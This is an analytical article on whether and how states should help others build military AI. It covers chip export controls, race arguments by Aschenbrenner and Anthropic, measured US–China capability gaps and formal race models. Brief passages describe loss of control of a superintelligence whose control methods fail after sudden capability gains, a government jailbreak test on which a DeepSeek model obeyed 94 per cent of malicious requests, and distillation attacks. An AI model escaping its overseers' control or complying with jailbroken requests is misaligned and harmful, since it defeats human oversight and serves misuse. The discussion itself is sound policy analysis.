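# Geopolitical arguments for helping China and other states develop AI for military capability

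## What it means to help a state build military AI

Some officials, executives and researchers argue that a state should get help building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because its security, or peace with its rivals, depends on the technology. They make this argument for the United States, China, and other countries that buy from either. One concrete question is whether an American company should sell a Chinese firm chips that China's army could also use.

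US officials have already had to decide such cases, even though inspecting a chip can't show who will end up using it. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports, citing House of Representatives committee records, that the US Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 880,000 AI chips. More than 30 per cent were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms with links to the Chinese military. Tencent, a Chinese internet company that had been on the list since January 2025, got permission to buy 150,000. The approvals covered processors such as Nvidia's H200, which the American chip designer had stopped shipping to China by November 2026.

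### Why AI is dual-use

Export lawyers call a product dual-use if it has both civilian and military purposes. Many products qualify, including trucks. AI is an awkward case because its most capable systems are general. A model that can summarise documents, write software and draw up plans can do so for a bank or for a general staff. This is especially true of frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models, can also serve either purpose.

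Intelligence analysis is the clearest military use of AI. Armed forces collect far more video, intercepted messages and satellite imagery than their analysts can review, and since 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven has used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Factories use the same kind of image recognition to spot faulty parts.

The overlap is even closer in cyber operations. When a model finds a flaw in a program so that the owner can repair it, an attacker could use the same flaw to break in.

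AI comes closest to the use of force in planning and targeting. Court filings from June 2026 showed that the Pentagon had used a government version of Grok, a model from the American developer xAI, in its Maven Smart System during operations against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Private companies and the military are also hard to separate. As of 2021, most of the Chinese military's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies rather than state arms-makers. Rivals may also see a link between a company and its country's military where hardly any exists. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's ability as an extension of American state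 power.

### The forms that help can take

Chips are the form of help that governments watch most closely. They regulate chip sales through export controls, laws that require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* recounts that the United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 to keep China from getting processors that could support advanced AI and military applications. A delivered chip keeps working even if relations between the two countries break down, so the seller's leverage is mostly limited to future deliveries.

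A customer can also use advanced chips without importing them, through "remote access". The customer typically rents capacity in someone else's data centre and receives no hardware, software or technology, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For years the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, advised that its rules did not cover such a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not import a chip might therefore rent time on the same chip in a third country. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule against this way of getting round the restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and it requires a licence for advanced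 chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Unlike the seller of a chip, a provider of rented computing can switch off the customer's access.

Publishing a model's weights is at the other extreme. The weights are the numbers, or parameters, that a model acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or adapt the model. A developer that releases an open-weight model does not choose who benefits and cannot take the model back.

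Shared research is an older form of help than the others, and harder to recognise because scientists regard it as ordinary work. Chinese researchers made up 10 per cent of the presenters at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2012 and 23 per cent in 2017. The proposed joint US–China AI laboratory would make this kind of exchange state policy.

Sharing safety methods may also help a state build military AI. These are ways to test a model for dangerous behaviour, keep it within its instructions and stop thieves from copying it. Commanders want systems that do as they are told, and a method that makes a model more reliable may make it easier to put into a weapon. Sharing these methods can still look like the most innocent kind of help, because an accident with a powerful system in one country could hurt people in another.

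The last form of help is direct work for a ministry of defence, where the military purpose is clear. Patell and Guest cite the Pentagon's awards, with a ceiling of US$200 million, to the American developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### The terms of the debate

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to feel safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. The classic account, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), gives the example of Britain, which wanted a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that strong would also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain.

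A balance of power is a distribution of military strength in which no state can dominate the others. Britain pursued one for centuries by trying to stop any single power from ruling continental Europe.

A decisive strategic advantage is the opposite condition, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state. For example, a country would have one if its AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher carrying a rival's nuclear missiles, so that the rival could no longer threaten to strike back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, calls this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from a lesser superiority that would let a state subdue others but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Patell and Guest add that the holder must be able to sustain the position indefinitely. They doubt that anyone will achieve this, because the holder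 would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level, and a set of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

Arms-race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states in which the loser's security is at risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used it when he wrote that AI companies in democracies must have better models than China's if the democracies want to prevail. The framing may be accurate, but it also tends to limit the options people consider. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and favoured building on that basis, without considering the case in which neither built.

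### Four arguments for helping

The victory argument is that our side must win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps under the name "dominance doctrine". Once AI systems do most AI research themselves, a small lead produces a larger one. The leader then turns its better AI into new weapons and defences, and eventually it can disarm everyone else with few resources and little risk. This assumes that the people who run such a system can keep it under control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper critical of the race, summarises the reasoning that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) brings a decisive military advantage, the United States could not tolerate an adversary having it first. Under this argument, the help goes to one's own state and its allies.

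The dependence argument seems to favor selling to a rival, because a rival that depends on the seller is partly under its control. The sales pay for the seller's next generation of products, take customers from the rival's own manufacturers, and give the seller something to withhold in a crisis. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". The argument depends largely on how long the buyer needs the seller, since a buyer that uses foreign chips while it builds its own industry is dependent only for a while.

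The parity argument applies the idea of a balance of power to AI and holds that rough equality prevents war. If neither side can disarm the other, neither gains by attacking. If neither is about to fall too far behind to catch up, neither has a motive for preventive war, a war that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. What matters is the capability gap, which is how far the second-placed developer or state is behind the leader, in months or in model performance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the gap need not be zero, because very advanced AI might confer a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems but not over a rival only slightly behind. The historical evidence is mixed. Historians have credited the European balance of power with the long stretches of peace between 1848 and 1914, and have also blamed it for the series of crises that ended in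 the First World War.

In the exchange argument, a state offers some of its technology to a rival, and the rival accepts limits in return. Amadori and colleagues quote a version proposed by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading advocate of the victory argument. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. Equals could conceivably make an exchange too, though neither could dictate the terms. In both versions, the state sharing its technology has to be able to check that the other side keeps its word.

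These arguments lead to different conclusions about the Tencent sale. Under the victory argument, Washington should refuse it because every chip narrows the American lead. Under the dependence argument, Washington should allow it, preferably with chips older than the seller's best. Someone who believes in parity might sell China even the best chips for as long as China was behind. Under the exchange argument, Washington should withhold the licence until Beijing has promised something in return. Politicians do invoke two of these arguments at once, but at some point they have to choose one aim over the other.

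### Coordination, and why safety comes into it

The main opposing view is that states should limit the race by agreeing on what not to build, how fast to go, or which uses to rule out. Jervis also gives the logic for this view by comparing two simple games. In both, each player either holds back or arms, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from best (1) to worst (4).

| Outcome for one player | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
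|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival arms | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both players want mutual restraint most, and only mistrust keeps them from it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. If they play it repeatedly with no fixed end, restraint becomes possible too. Jervis lists what makes it more likely: larger gains from restraint, smaller gains from cheating, smaller losses from being cheated, larger losses if both arm, and more confidence that the other side will cooperate.

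He thinks that the fear of being cheated (the bottom row) contributes most to the dilemma, because a state that could survive the other side's cheating can afford to wait and see. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. People who believe that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage will think the harm from being cheated is as great as it could be. So people who disagree about whether such an advantage is possible will usually disagree about coordination as well.

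Advocates of coordination add that racing is itself dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state that expects to be left behind may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also expects some leaders to consider preventive action. But coordination requires trust, and Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors. Patell and Guest find the same problem in AI, where a government that sincerely promises restraint today may want something else once it has overwhelming power, and its rivals know this. Governments have still reached small agreements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and their countries held further talks on AI in 2026.

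Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and time that a developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause harm. Most of it could go into getting ahead instead. A competitor can catch up during a month of testing before release, and Patell and Guest note that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the systems are. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought that accepts nearly all of the victory argument's claims about the power of superintelligence but denies that anyone is on course to control it. If that school is right, the first state to build superintelligence will lose along with everyone else.

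A state with a comfortable lead in military AI has time to slow down and test its systems, whether or not it chooses to, but it may feel too rushed to do so if a rival is only a few weeks behind. Help that narrows the gap could therefore make a preventive war less likely but an accident more likely.

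## The argument that the United States must win

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American victory in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). The help he had in mind was for his own country's AI developers. He wanted them to protect their research from Chinese spies, build their data centres at home and work with the military. His argument has four premises:

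1. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. Somebody will build it soon, and China has a real chance of being first.
3. The world would be safer with the United States in the lead than with China.
4. A long lead would give the leader time to make the technology safe.

Aschenbrenner supports the military premise with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power, for instance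 by sending swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage its launchers.

In 2024 he rated China's best models as no better than those of second-tier American developers, but he expected China to catch up. It could already make usable AI chips, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that spies could steal the algorithms. He also thought human-level AI might arrive around 2027.

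Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he bases his preference for an American lead on the country's ability to correct its mistakes, not on Americans having better values. A dictator with an obedient robot army and reliable lie detectors would have no coup or revolt to fear, so his mistakes could last indefinitely.

Under the safety premise, winning the race is a precaution. Aschenbrenner believes that superhuman systems will be hard to control, and that their developers may have to stop for six months at a critical point or move a large share of their compute to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could do that, but he expects that one with a two-month lead would not dare.

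He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly broke the treaty could win before the others had time to respond. By contrast, when the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, neither could gain much by cheating because each kept thousands of warheads.

### What Anthropic kept and changed

In *2028* (2026), the AI company Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI and that a comfortable lead is good for safety. It says that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate AI.

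But Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finish line, over how capable a country's models are, how widely its economy uses them, how many other countries adopt them, and how well its politics survive the upheaval. A country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by using them more widely. Anthropic expects AI to shift the military balance, but doesn't claim that the leader could disarm a nuclear power. It says that new abilities in targeting or hacking could be in military use within weeks.

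The two also disagree about what is holding China back. Aschenbrenner thought electricity and construction would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, which would favour China. Anthropic thinks China mainly lacks chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

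The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and cheap enough to spread through much of the world, and China's military hackers have become more dangerous.

Anthropic asks for three sets of policies to bring about the better version. First, it wants the government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. (The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access partly addressed the use of chips in foreign data centres.) Second, it wants action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses fake accounts to collect a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Third, it wants the government to promote exports of American AI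 so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety in the meantime, though it thinks the talks will go best if the United States has a large lead.

### How large the lead is

Several organisations have tried to measure the American lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test was lenient towards open models, since one counted as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5 per cent of the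 statistical resamples. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

The four months are not a measure of China's distance from the United States, because American developers publish open models too, and Chinese developers keep some of theirs closed. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, however, including Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly, and found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months.

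The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated break-in to a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the break-in as a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than the four-to-seven-month range suggests, falling short of a model that was released seven months before it and was not among the best at hacking even at release.

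Neither figure measures how far China's armed forces are behind America's. That also depends on how much compute each military has, what data it can feed its models, and whether its officers have learned to use them. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and nobody was defending its simulated network. The figures also exclude unreleased models. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be wider than four months, both for this reason and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But its private tests may have been unfair to the open models, which testers often ran through outside hosting companies that can degrade performance.

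After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators concluded that the United States had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had refuted the usual estimate that the US was six to eight months ahead.

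AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested K3's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report preliminary results in which K3 reached step 17 of 32 in the simulated break-in on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. They also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of these into attacks that could run any code on the target, and K3 did so with none of them. These results matter more for judging the military balance than a ranking in web design does.

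Other measurements are in the same range. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. CAISI (2026) separately judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead in released models, which is much less than the safety premise requires. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years, and the measured lead is closer to the two months he feared. It is also close to the situation in Anthropic's bad scenario.

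Even a long national lead would help only if someone could decide to use it to pause development. American developers compete with each other as well as with China, and one that stopped for six months would lose ground first to its American rivals.

The short lead also weakens the military premise. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of four to eight months would be worth roughly three to seven years of ordinary military progress, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, a few months could separate a system about as capable as a person from one far beyond any person. He may be right, but with a lead as short as today's, the case for a decisive advantage depends almost entirely on progress being that sudden.

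### How a race could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if the assumptions behind it are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

On those assumptions, China's leaders would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their country's existence, because it could take away their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They would have a reason to strike first, while they still could. They might attack data centres and chip factories with malware or conventional missiles and bet that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly resorted to military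 force.

They consider three ways in which the United States might race without provoking an attack:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. In that case, the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, since it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
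- China might believe that it could still win, and so prefer racing to fighting. For this to be true the race would have to be close, which would leave no time for safety.

The last point weakens Aschenbrenner's argument the most. He wants the United States to have a long lead so that it can be careful, but a long lead would also give China the strongest motive to attack.

Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, at least in the early period. His remedy is the non-interference deal described earlier, which he would offer China only once an American win was clear. The timing is a problem because China has little reason to sign while it can still hope to win. Once the outcome is clear, it has to choose between trusting the promise and attacking before it's too late.

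The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and nobody attacked its bomb factories. This gives supporters of racing some reason to think that rivals wouldn't attack American AI projects either. But as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out, a country can now hit targets anywhere in the world. An attacker would still risk American retaliation. China's leaders would probably take that risk only if they were nearly certain that American superintelligence would be decisive, and it's hard to see how they could be. This doubt makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also weakens the case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would be decisive.

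Losing control of the system is another danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the military premise makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. To be decisive, it would also have to overpower every other advanced AI, and it could probably do so only if its abilities had grown very suddenly. Methods of control that worked on earlier versions might then fail before anyone had time to replace them. This objection is much stronger against Aschenbrenner than against Anthropic, whose argument doesn't depend on a sudden victory.

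Even if the system did as it was told, the people controlling it, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same advantage over the rest of their country that they had over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a machine built only to obey would carry it out. A hurried and secret project would give Congress and the public little chance to insist on safeguards.

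This weakens the premise that an American lead is safer but doesn't overturn it, because China's leaders start with fewer checks on their power. Anthropic also offers some evidence on safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. These are real differences in how developers guard against misuse, but they don't help much in judging which country would keep better control of a superintelligence.

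### Whether China would stop

Supporters of the race can accept all these dangers and still answer that China will not stop. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that supports this reply. American leaders might think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They might also think that, if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and that this would be just as bad. If so, a government that cares only about survival will go ahead.

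They respond that the 20 per cent isn't fixed, because China's decision depends on what it expects the United States to do. They call the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt, and give it illustrative scores. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation to give each side that much confidence.

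But the result is very sensitive to the score for racing alone, which depends on how bad one thinks winning would be. If the score is 9 instead of 2, each side needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. If it's above 10, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably put it above 10, since he thinks a clear American win followed by a generous settlement is the safest outcome available. Katzke and Futerman put it at 2 because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy.

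Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail because cheating would be hard to detect. Civilian and military systems look almost the same, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose other secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to police, because it would need the very largest data centres and no country's economy would depend on it until it was finished.

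Events since then have made this harder to believe. The companies with the most capable models are selling them to the public, and Anthropic expects further progress on such models to produce AI that transforms the world. There might be no separate superintelligence project for an inspector to find, only work on a company's next product. Katzke and Futerman also admit that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less compute.

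The claim that China will not stop also assumes that China is already racing to build superintelligence. Chinese government plans put far more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. If those plans accurately reflect what Beijing wants, an all-out American effort to build superintelligence first could prompt China to start racing too.

### Who promoted the race story

American companies have been telling Washington since at least 2017 that the United States is in an AI race with China. That year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

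Other companies have used the argument for other purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The chief executive of Scale AI, a data company that won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America had to win the "AI war". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety. The website said the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI submitted comments that mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

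Aschenbrenner benefited from his argument too. Soon after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. Anthropic also stands to gain from the policies it asks for, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors and a crackdown on distillation would protect its products.

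The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research groups that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking on China. It also discloses that the foundation's former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

The financial interests of people who tell the race story don't settle whether it is true. A speaker's motive matters most when the speaker's word is the only evidence, as it was for Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project. Government testers in two countries have measured parts of the American lead, so readers don't have to take a company's word for its size. But nobody can yet test the claim that a lead would be decisive, and several of the people who make it most confidently have a financial stake in it.

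Companies use the argument that the United States must win to support particular policies, but those policies need separate evidence. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic says it wins by keeping them from China. They can't both be right, and the existence of a race doesn't show which one is. Likewise, someone who believes the United States must stay ahead can still ask how much a few safety tests in California would have reduced its lead.

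The story may also affect what China does, whether or not it's true. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That's only one remark, but it fits the pattern of a security dilemma, in which one country's talk of winning undercuts people in the other who want to slow down.

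## What models of a race predict about safety

Aschenbrenner assumed that a country with a long lead would use it to be careful and that a country with a short lead would be afraid to slow down. Economists and political scientists have put this kind of reasoning into mathematical models. The models make clear which assumptions a conclusion needs, though they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do. Researchers can also change the size of the gap in these models to work out how helping the side that is behind affects safety.

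### How a lead buys safety

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or countries, and three numbers describe each of them:

- **Capability** is how good the team is at building AI. The team can't change it during the race.
- **Safety**, written *s*, is how much care the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team chooses it.
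- **Enmity**, written *e*, is how much the team minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

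Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader would like to take every precaution, but each precaution lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) instead. Overtaking therefore pays when

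*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety to *D*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the laggard a reason to challenge it.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The laggard would then get 0.3 whether it overtook the leader (0.6 − 0.3) or let the leader win (half of 0.6), so it gains nothing by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety.

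In this model, help that only narrows the lead makes a disaster more likely. If enmity is 1 and chip sales cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 per cent. Help that reduces enmity makes a disaster less likely, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce it. A single sale might both narrow the lead and reduce enmity. But safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so a sale that halved the lead would also have to halve enmity to leave safety unchanged, which a commercial sale is unlikely to do. According to the dependence argument, sales give the seller leverage over the buyer, but that is different from making the buyer care less about who wins.

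The exception is when the lead is larger than the enmity. The leader is then already taking every precaution and can give away some of its lead without reducing safety. With enmity at 0.5, for example, the gap could shrink from 0.8 to 0.5 before safety began to fall. So the model allows some help between states that are far apart in capability and only mild rivals.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues offers less support for bringing in new competitors. If enmity is 1, teams' capabilities range from 0 to 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. A supplier that turned a third country into a serious contender would add a team. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the number of teams.

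A later model reverses the result about the gap for some pairs of rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe let each state choose between deploying a technology now and waiting until it understands the technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up adds to the danger. But if they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close, it will gamble on an unsafe version because that is its best chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk because the laggard has less need to gamble.

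This result offers some support for the parity argument, but only when rivals are bitter enemies, which is when they are least likely to help each other.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a disaster is least likely when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team then can't tell whether it is ahead, so it doesn't know whether it needs to skimp on safety.

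The other two cases are less simple to compare. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. Each team's capability falls within a range, and the maximum capability is the top of that range. With a higher maximum, skill affects the result more and cutting corners affects it less.

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
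|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, learning about the rival makes things worse. In the second it makes them better.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain more of this by dropping the older model's assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety is again *D*/*e*.

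Learning about a rival can then either reduce or increase the risks states take. If two states discover that they are far apart, the laggard sees little point in cutting corners on safety and the leader has less need to. If they discover that they are nearly level, both cut corners to get ahead.

Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. When the smallest edge settles the race, close rivals sacrifice a lot of safety to get it, and public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than secrecy. When luck plays a bigger part, cutting corners helps a close rival very little, so both sides quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability also become more careful, but more slowly. In the example the three researchers plot, public knowledge is no longer more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness falls below 6. At that level, a state that scores 0.3 higher than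 its rival still wins about 86 per cent of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge thus applies mainly when the rivals are bitter and a tiny lead can decide the race. Published estimates put the American lead at four to eight months. If a lead that small could decide a war, publishing the estimates would give both countries a reason to cut corners on safety. Otherwise, publishing them would probably make the race safer.

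Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with races from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He gave no proof, but the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while it had 40. The researchers treat this as a case in which the gap was large and information about capabilities was private, and suggest that real evidence of a Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans from racing.

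The paper uses the space race as its example of a small gap and public information. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States sped up its programme and launched one four months later.

These cases illustrate the models more than they test them. They involve the same two countries in the same year, and the rocket that carried Sputnik was an intercontinental missile. Calling one gap large and the other small is a matter of judgement, and the number of missiles a country built is weak evidence of how carefully it built them.

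The history of the atomic bomb fits the point about decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Its spending on the project rose steeply, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though some of the physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown was very unlikely.

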